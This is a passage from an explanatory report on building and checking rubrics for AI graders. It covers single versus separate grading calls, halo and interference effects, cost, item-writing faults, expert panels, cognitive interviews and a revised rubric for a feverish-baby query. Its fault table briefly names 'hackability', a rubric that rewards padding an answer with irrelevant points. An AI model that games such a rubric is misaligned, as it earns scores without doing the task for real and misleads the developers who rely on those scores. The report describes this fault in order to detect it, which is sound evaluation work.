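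On instruction following, GPT-4o's tau was 0.536 for the overall rating, 0.464 for criteria judged in separate calls and 0.167 for criteria judged together in one call. The drop from separate calls to one call was statistically significant. The first two figures are harder to compare, because the overall ratings were tested against people's overall ratings and the criteria against people's verdicts on the criteria. Yes-or-no verdicts also create many ties. If half the human verdicts are "yes" and the grader gives finely graded probabilities, tau can't exceed 0.71 even if the grader separates every "yes" from every "no".

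A fairer comparison tests both formats against people's overall ratings, which Huynh and colleagues did in an additional analysis.

| Task | GPT-4o: overall | GPT-4o: separate calls | GPT-4o: one call | Llama: overall | Llama: separate calls | Llama: one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 0.437 | 0.279 | 0.271 | 0.576 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Essays on a passage, set 1 | 0.695 | 0.669 | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.674 |
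| Essays on a passage, set 2 | 0.629 | 0.585 | 0.595 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.592 |
| Instruction following | 0.536 | 0.474 | 0.340 | 0.470 | 0.421 | 0.183 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the overall rating agreed better with people's judgments than the separately graded criteria did, although the paper gives no significance tests for these differences.

The method of combining the criteria may explain part of the difference. For essays, Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. An essay with much better ideas but slightly worse punctuation therefore wouldn't count as better. The rule was particularly unsuitable for the persuasive essays, because the original raters were told to ignore spelling and grammar, but one of the criteria covered them. For instruction following, the researchers used the share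 of "yes" verdicts, which gives a trivial requirement as much weight as an essential one. Even the experts' own overall ratings and yes-or-no totals had a tau of only about 0.53, so the two formats evidently measured somewhat different things.

Adding three scored essays and background from the raters' guidelines to the separate calls significantly raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 essay criteria. For word choice in the persuasive essays, tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama's results were mixed, and its agreement fell significantly on three of the five criteria for those essays. On instruction following, adding examples and context barely changed GPT-4o's result (0.464 to 0.471), perhaps because each instruction had its own questions and the examples answered different ones.

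For overall ratings of instruction following, three examples raised tau from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, but neither gain was statistically significant.

### Halo and order effects

When a grader judges all the criteria in one call, its verdicts can influence each other. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described a similar problem in army officers' ratings of men. The ratings for physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than those qualities plausibly are. He called this a halo because an officer's general impression of a man seemed to affect every rating.

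The order of the criteria can also matter. If a grader explains each verdict before moving to the next criterion, its earlier explanations become part of the text it bases later verdicts on. An early mistake, or just a harsh choice of words, can then affect the rest of the list.

Huynh and colleagues found that both graders leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered all the instruction-following questions in one call. Their answers were closer to people's when the questions were asked in separate calls. This could be a halo effect or a general lean towards "yes". The evidence for an order effect is weaker. In the essay results, agreement with people was lowest on the third criterion, language, in both single and separate calls, so language was probably just harder to grade.

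*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a more direct test. This study defines rubric interference as a change in the verdict on one criterion caused by the other criteria in the same call. The researchers kept the answer and the criterion fixed and changed the list in four ways:

- They graded a criterion alone and then with the full list.
- They compared a shorter list with a longer one that contained it.
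- They shuffled the order.
- They added criteria from unrelated conversations.

The table shows how often a checklist item got the same verdict when graded alone as when graded with the full list. ResearchQA is a set of scientific questions with ratings from 0 to 4 instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

| Grader | HealthBench: same verdict | HealthBench: whole list the same | ResearchQA: same rating | ResearchQA: whole list the same |
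|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 81.9% | 22% | 77.4% | 22% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.4% | 34% | 76.8% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88.7% | 36% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 8% | 71.1% | 12% |

Random variation can't explain these changes, because each grader gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the same call. But the figures for whole lists make the problem look worse than it is. If each of ten verdicts independently had an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would stay the same only 30% of the time. The HealthBench test set was also small, with about 50 conversations.

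Shuffling the list had a similar effect to lengthening it. When the criteria were reordered, Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict 90% of the time on HealthBench and 74% on ResearchQA. The number of criteria mattered mainly for ratings. On ResearchQA, the rating given in a list differed from the rating given alone by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, agreement was 89.5% with two criteria and 88.4% with eight, so splitting a long yes-or-no list into short ones might achieve little.

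Interference between criteria can also push scores apart, whereas a halo effect would keep them close. In one example, Qwen3 14B graded a short answer about business ethics. It gave comprehension and factuality 3 out of 5 each when it graded them separately. When it graded them together with a third criterion, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2.

A changed verdict is also not necessarily worse. On HealthBench, Qwen3 32B agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts slightly more often with separate calls (83.0%) than with one call (81.5%), while Qwen3 8B agreed less often with separate calls (72.9% against 77.3%). GPT-4.1 is only another AI grader, so these figures don't show which method was more accurate. But the researchers acknowledge that related criteria could give a weak grader useful context.

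They also trained graders to give each question in a list the same verdict as when it was asked alone. For Qwen3 14B, the share of ResearchQA ratings that stayed the same rose from 76.8% to 90.0%. Training did not help Qwen3 32B on HealthBench. The training teaches a grader to match its own separate verdicts, so it would also preserve any mistakes in them.

### The price of separate calls

Grading every HealthBench criterion separately takes 48,562 calls for each model under test, compared with 5,000 if the grader handles each conversation in one call. Each separate call also repeats the conversation, the answer and the instructions. If these take up 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and each of 11 criteria adds 50, separate calls send 22,550 tokens in total, nearly nine times the 2,550 sent in a single call. The difference in cost is smaller with providers that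 charge less for repeated text.

The benefit of separate calls depends on the grader and the task. For GPT-4o on instruction following, the criteria were almost useless when a single call was used. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch found a clear difference in accuracy between the two methods in only four combinations of grader and dataset. Before paying for separate calls, a developer can grade a sample of human-labelled answers both ways. If the cheaper method agrees with people equally well, changes in individual verdicts may not matter for comparing systems, but they could still matter for a pass mark or a safety criterion.

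### When a checklist helps an AI grader

A developer can also use a checklist to prepare the grader for an overall judgment. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues tested this with eight graders in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025). The graders were GPT-4o and seven smaller models. GPT-4o also wrote six types of checklist, which differed in length, detail and how they were written. The graders answered each item with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and then gave their overall judgment. When they had no checklist, they explained their reasoning before judging.

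The researchers expected checklists to help most when a grader was unsure, so they ran each grader ten times without a checklist and added one only if the grader's judgments varied too much. One task was to choose the better of two answers (885 pairs), and the other was to rate single answers from 1 to 5 (250 answers).

Using checklists selectively helped significantly in 20 of the 48 combinations of grader and checklist type when graders chose between two answers, and in none when they rated single answers. No type of checklist was consistently best. Six of the eight graders did worst with no checklist when choosing between answers, and half did worst with the basic checklist when rating single answers.

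The difference between the tasks may come from the human labels. People agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, whereas the experts' ratings of single answers correlated at 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones, and a checklist can't bring a grader much closer to people who disagree with each other. Huynh and colleagues used the same ratings for instruction following and found that GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 when all three experts gave the same overall rating but 0.220 when all three differed. Furuhashi and colleagues found that many checklist items that did little to improve agreement with people resembled items that people had written. The experts may therefore have overlooked some of their own stated requirements when giving overall ratings.

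Sharma and colleagues compared yes-or-no verdicts on their research reports with a three-level scale that allowed partial credit. Agreement with people, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating reports any better. But guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common levels and 0.33 with three, so much of the 20-point gap comes from the number of levels. The rest of the gap is a reason to prefer yes or no when a middle level has no clear description.

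### Which format suits which quality

Neither format is more reliable in general, so the choice should depend on what the grader has to judge.

| Quality | Suitable format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A specific fact or action | Yes-or-no criterion | The grader can point to it in the answer |
| A dangerous statement or omission | Yes-or-no criterion with its own weight | An otherwise good answer could hide it in an overall rating |
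| Selection, emphasis and relevance | Overall rating with described levels | These depend on how the parts fit together |
| Tone and communication | Overall rating, checked closely against people | Human raters agree poorly in either format |

The first two recommendations have stronger support, from the ultrasound study and the high agreement on inserting a drip. The evidence for giving selection and emphasis an overall rating comes mostly from human experts and two AI graders from 2024. Current graders may handle separate criteria better, but they would still need a sensible rule for combining them.

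Many rubrics need both formats. Suppose two replies to the parent of the feverish baby meet every criterion in the repaired rubric, so both get full marks on the checklist. One opens by telling the parent to take the baby to an emergency department. The other gives the same advice in its eighth paragraph, after discussing teething and room temperature. A developer could add a rating of how easily a frightened parent would find the urgent advice: 4 points if it comes first, 2 if it comes later but stands out, and 0 if the parent has to search for it.

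## Finding faulty criteria before a rubric is used

The repairs to the fever rubric all addressed faults planted in it. A developer with a new rubric has to find the faults first, ideally before its scores influence which model to train or release. Test and survey designers check new items in four main ways: they apply writing rules, consult experts, interview a few respondents and analyse pilot results.

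### Item-writing rules

The easiest check is to read each item against a list of known faults. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) lists 31 guidelines compiled from 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. Many of them concern the answer options, which a yes-or-no criterion doesn't have. Others apply equally to rubrics, such as the advice to avoid negatives and clues to the right answer.

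*The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students* (Downing, 2005) measured what happens when teachers break these rules. Three judges, who had not seen the results, classified the 219 questions in four exams for medical students. They found faults in 100 of them, with the share ranging from 36% to 65% across the exams. The most common faults were negatively worded questions and unfocused ones, such as "It is correct that" followed by a list of statements.

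Every question had its own passing standard, so Downing could calculate who would have passed on the sound questions alone and on the faulty ones alone. Across 749 exam results, the pass rate was 86% on the sound questions and 77% on the faulty ones. In 102 cases the student passed only on the sound questions, and in 30 only on the faulty ones. Most of the gap came from one exam, where the pass rate was 85% on the sound questions and 50% on the faulty ones. In another exam, the two kinds of question were equally difficult.

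Reliability coefficients did not reveal the faulty questions, which were more reliable than the sound ones in three of the four exams after adjustment for the number of questions. Downing attributes this to bad wording adding systematic error, which reliability coefficients don't detect. However, the study was not an experiment, and the faulty questions may have covered harder material. Rush, Rankin and White (2016) note in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* that breaking a rule can also make a question easier than its author intended. Reviewers who read for faults can therefore identify which items to re-examine, but not how much each fault changes the scores.

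### Expert panels

Experts can judge whether an item belongs in the test at all. In 1975 C. H. Lawshe proposed asking each member of a panel whether an item is "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If $n_e$ of $N$ experts vote "essential", the content validity ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone votes "essential", 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. If four out of five people vote "essential", it is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6.

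Five experts who each tossed a coin would produce at least four "essential" votes 19% of the time, so four votes out of five are not strong support for a criterion. In *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, Ayre and Scally (2014) calculated how many votes it takes to bring this chance below 5%. A panel of five needs all five votes, a panel of ten needs nine, and a panel of twenty needs 15. The coin toss is a strict standard, because five experts who chose at random among Lawshe's three options would produce at least four "essential" votes only 4.5% of the time.

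A panel can agree that a criterion is essential without agreeing on what it means. Five physicians might all vote for "Gives appropriate advice about urgency" when two are thinking of a visit to the emergency department and three are thinking of a phone call. If two criteria duplicate each other, the panel would probably vote for both. Experts who see only the existing list may also overlook what is missing, so it helps to ask them what a good answer needs before showing them the rubric.

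### Cognitive interviews

In a cognitive interview, respondents say how they understood a question. They may think aloud as they answer, or the interviewer may ask follow-up questions. *What do you think it means?*, a 2024 guide for health researchers, suggests asking people to rephrase the question in their own words.

Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, studied how many cognitive interviews it takes to find problems in survey questions. They deliberately damaged 60 questions from established surveys and had ten interviewers, who didn't know about the damage, test them on 90 people. The interviews revealed 210 problems. On average, five interviews found 22% of them, 20 found half and 50 found about 80%. Small samples found a larger share of the serious problems than of the minor ones, but even samples of 80 missed some serious ones.

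The total of 210 may include false alarms. In *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* (2009), Blair and Conrad had already examined the mistakes that interviewers and independent judges make when detecting problems.

If a problem occurs in a share $p$ of interviews, and the interviewer notices it with probability $d$ when it occurs, the chance of finding it at least once in $n$ interviews is

$$P = 1 - (1 - dp)^n$$

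If a problem occurs in 10% of interviews and is noticed half the time it occurs, ten interviews have a 40% chance of finding it. Raising that to 80% takes 32 interviews. Some problems are harder to notice because people can't describe how they reached an answer. Someone who already holds an opinion, for example, may only be able to say that they hold it.

### Pilot statistics

A pilot, in which people answer the items, produces statistics that can show when an item is too easy, has low discrimination or overlaps with another. These statistics seldom show why, and an item that everyone misreads in the same way may look sound.

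Methods for finding faulty questions often give conflicting results. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, used five methods to rank 15 survey questions and found little consistency overall among the rankings. Expert ratings agreed fairly well with error rates from a statistical model, and cognitive interviews agreed with estimates of validity. Expert review is cheaper than interviewing and has found more problems in some studies. But Yan and colleagues note that earlier comparisons rarely established whether the reported problems made answers less accurate.

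| Method | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Negated, bundled, unfocused and leading wording | How much the wording matters |
| Expert panel | Inessential content, and missing content if asked | Different readings of the same words |
| Cognitive interviews | Misunderstandings | Rare problems, and reasoning people can't report |
| Pilot statistics | Uninformative or overlapping items | The cause, and errors that everyone shares |

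### Measuring faults in AI rubrics

Ankit Aich and colleagues at Snorkel AI, a data-labelling company, automated some of these checks in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. Their system, RIFT, classifies nine kinds of rubric fault. They developed it from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
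| Subjective language | "The summary is clear", with no standard for clarity |
| Ungrounded verification | "The invoice totals are correct", with no list of correct totals |
| Bundled requirements | One score for accuracy, clarity and brevity |
| Missing criteria | The task asks for a subject line, but no criterion covers it |
| Rigidity | Code must use one particular library, though others would work |
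| Redundant criteria | "Clear writing" and "Easy to understand" |
| Hackability | Points for listing ten advantages, relevant or not |
| Misalignment | Points for academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weights | 5 points for the filename and 1 for the main recommendation |

Aich and colleagues then took 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional work such as reports and half for command-line computing tasks. They inserted each of the first eight faults into a separate copy of every rubric, affecting about half of the criteria. They repeated this at two other levels of damage for 15 rubrics, producing 720 damaged variants in total.

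A simple statistical classifier identified the inserted fault from changes in 17 signals calculated for every rubric, including the number of criteria, the overlap between them and the average content validity ratio. It was right 75.0% of the time on the 480 variants with half of the criteria damaged, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the task and the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time. It identified none of the 60 cases of ungrounded verification and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

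The comparison gives the classifier an advantage. Claude's test included undamaged rubrics, and on the damaged ones alone Claude was right about 61% of the time. More importantly, the classifier compared each damaged rubric with its own clean version. Deleting, duplicating or merging criteria changes their number, so having the clean version makes these three faults much easier to identify. A developer checking a new rubric has no clean version and can't tell whether the number has changed. Subjective language and ungrounded verification, the faults closest to this report's subject, also had the weakest measured effects. They reduced measured relevance only slightly, and the classifier often confused them.

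One signal, the rubric's average relevance, moved the wrong way when criteria were merged. It rose because a bundled criterion relates to more of the task. A developer who used that average to improve a rubric could therefore end up bundling more criteria.

The ninth fault, miscalibrated weights, was tested separately. Among the 48 expert rubrics that allowed the comparison, 10 tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5 simulated the five-member panel that decided which criteria were essential, so the result shows that the model's ratings differed from the human authors' weights, not that the weights were wrong. Chance could also explain much of the result. The average correlation between weight and importance was 0.195, and the rubrics had about 14 criteria each. Even if the true correlation were 0.195 in every rubric, about a quarter of rubrics that short would show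 a negative one.

### A checking procedure

Developers can combine the human methods with the experiments on AI graders. Each step below has some support, but the full sequence is untested. The workload estimates assume ten criteria and 50 trial answers, so grading everything once takes 500 verdicts.

| Step | Cost | Fault it finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert review | A few hours each for several experts | Missing, inessential, bundled or leading criteria | Add, delete or rewrite criteria |
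| 2. Paraphrase and reversal tests | 1,000 AI verdicts for one of each | Sensitivity to wording; criteria the grader ignores or inverts | Describe one visible action, or change the grader |
| 3. Repeated runs | 1,000 AI verdicts for each extra run of the original and the paraphrase | Random variation | Clarify the threshold, or average several runs |
| 4. Several graders | 1,000 AI verdicts for two more models | Competing readings; differences in severity | List the readings and find answers that separate them |
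| 5. Human-labelled sample | 1,000 human verdicts with two people per answer, or 17 hours at a minute each | Errors that all the graders share | Choose the reading people intended, or settle a real disagreement |
| 6. Item statistics | Little, if many systems have already been graded | Uninformative, reversed or redundant criteria | Read each flagged criterion before changing it |

Expert review comes first because a criterion can have good statistics and still be irrelevant. In *From Structure to Validity*, a program chose between reworded criteria by how well they separated answers and how consistently graders applied them. Of the criteria it chose, 17.84% were invalid for the task. When the program first filtered criteria by meaning, none were invalid, but this was guaranteed because the filter used the same test that determined validity. Average accuracy rose only from 49.0% to 49.9%.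 Experts can use the list of nine faults as a reminder of what to look for. AI models can also flag criteria that may be faulty, but they often disagree about which ones are.

For the second step, the developer needs a paraphrase of the criterion, which should leave the verdict unchanged, and its exact opposite, which should reverse the verdict. If the criterion is "Tells the parent to get medical help now", the paraphrase could be "Advises the parent to contact a medical service immediately" and the opposite could be "Leaves out any instruction to get medical help now". If the verdict changes for the paraphrase or stays the same for the opposite, something is wrong with the criterion or the grader.

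Some changes between wordings will be random, so the developer also needs repeated runs with the wording unchanged.

Adding other graders can reveal interpretations of a criterion that a single model never applies. If the graders disagree, the developer should look for the words they interpret differently. The criterion may still be ambiguous even if they agree, as it was in the Thai bar exam, where none of the AI graders interpreted it as the strict examiner did.

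People should grade both answers that divided the graders and a random sample. The divisive answers help in choosing between interpretations of a criterion, but they understate how often the grader agrees with people, so the random sample is needed to estimate overall agreement. Fifty answers are enough to expose a badly misread criterion but not to measure accuracy precisely. If the grader matches people on 45 of 50, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 79% to 96%.

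Finding rare errors takes more answers. By the formula for cognitive interviews, 50 answers have a 92% chance of including at least one that triggers an error that occurs in 5% of answers, and a 64% chance if the error occurs in 2%. These figures assume that somebody notices the error. Developers can write test answers that contain dangerous but rare mistakes rather than wait for them to appear.

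Item statistics come last because they need verdicts on many answers, preferably from many systems. A safety criterion may be worth keeping even if almost every system meets it. After any substantial change, the developer should repeat the relevant checks on new answers.

### Asking the grader for its reasons

An AI grader's explanation is the nearest equivalent to a cognitive interview. Suppose a grader accepts "Ask a pharmacist" for a criterion about recommending a doctor and explains that a pharmacist is a health professional. The explanation shows that the grader misread the criterion, which a reader could not tell from the verdict alone. Asking the grader to restate the criterion before it sees an answer may expose the same problem.

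A developer can test the grader's explanation by changing the feature it mentions, since the explanation alone doesn't prove how the grader decided. If the explanation attributes a pass to the answer's mention of a pharmacist, removing the sentence with that mention should make the answer fail. If the answer still passes, the mention wasn't necessary for the verdict.

### The revised fever rubric

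The repairs from the earlier sections give this rubric, with 16 positive points:

| Criterion | Points | Replaces |
|---|---|---|
| "Tells the parent to get medical help now, by phone or in person" | 8 | Criteria 1, 4 and 5 |
| "Tells the parent that it is safe to wait and watch the baby at home" | −3 | Criterion 2 |
| "Asks how the temperature was taken" | 1 | Part of criterion 3 |
| "Asks whether the baby is feeding" | 3 | Part of criterion 3 |
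| "How easily would a frightened parent find the advice to get help now?" First in the reply: 4. Later but prominent: 2. Hard to find or absent: 0. | 0 to 4 | New |

The evidence for these changes is uneven:

| Change | Evidence from AI graders? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the action instead of "appropriate" advice | Partly | Explaining questions made survey answers more accurate, but rewriting criteria did not detectably bring AI graders closer to people. |
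| Removing "rightly" and "unsafe" | No, human studies only | Experiments on slanted questions |
| Replacing a negated requirement with a fault | Yes | Low-cost graders were inconsistent between affirmative and negated forms |
| Splitting the two questions | Partly | Splitting changed AI graders' scores, but only survey research suggests a gain in validity |
| Merging the criteria about urgent care | No, human studies only | Removing redundant items from an offender checklist left its predictions unchanged. Automatic merging made AI graders less accurate. |
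| Rating how easy the advice is to find | Partly | Overall ratings often matched people better than separate criteria did, but nobody tested this particular rating |

The physicians still have to approve the weights.

The reply "Ring your doctor now. Is the baby feeding?" could score anywhere from 0.35 to 1.00 under the original rubric, depending on whether a phone call counts as appropriate advice and urgent help, and whether one question is enough for criterion 3. It scores 15 of 16 points, or 0.94, under the revised rubric. A reply that only sends the baby to an emergency department scores 0.75.

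The revised rubric still has at least one ambiguity. "Ring your doctor today" might or might not count as getting help "now". The answer affects 8 points, plus up to 4 more for the position of the advice. The developer should ask the physicians about that reply and add their decision to the criterion.
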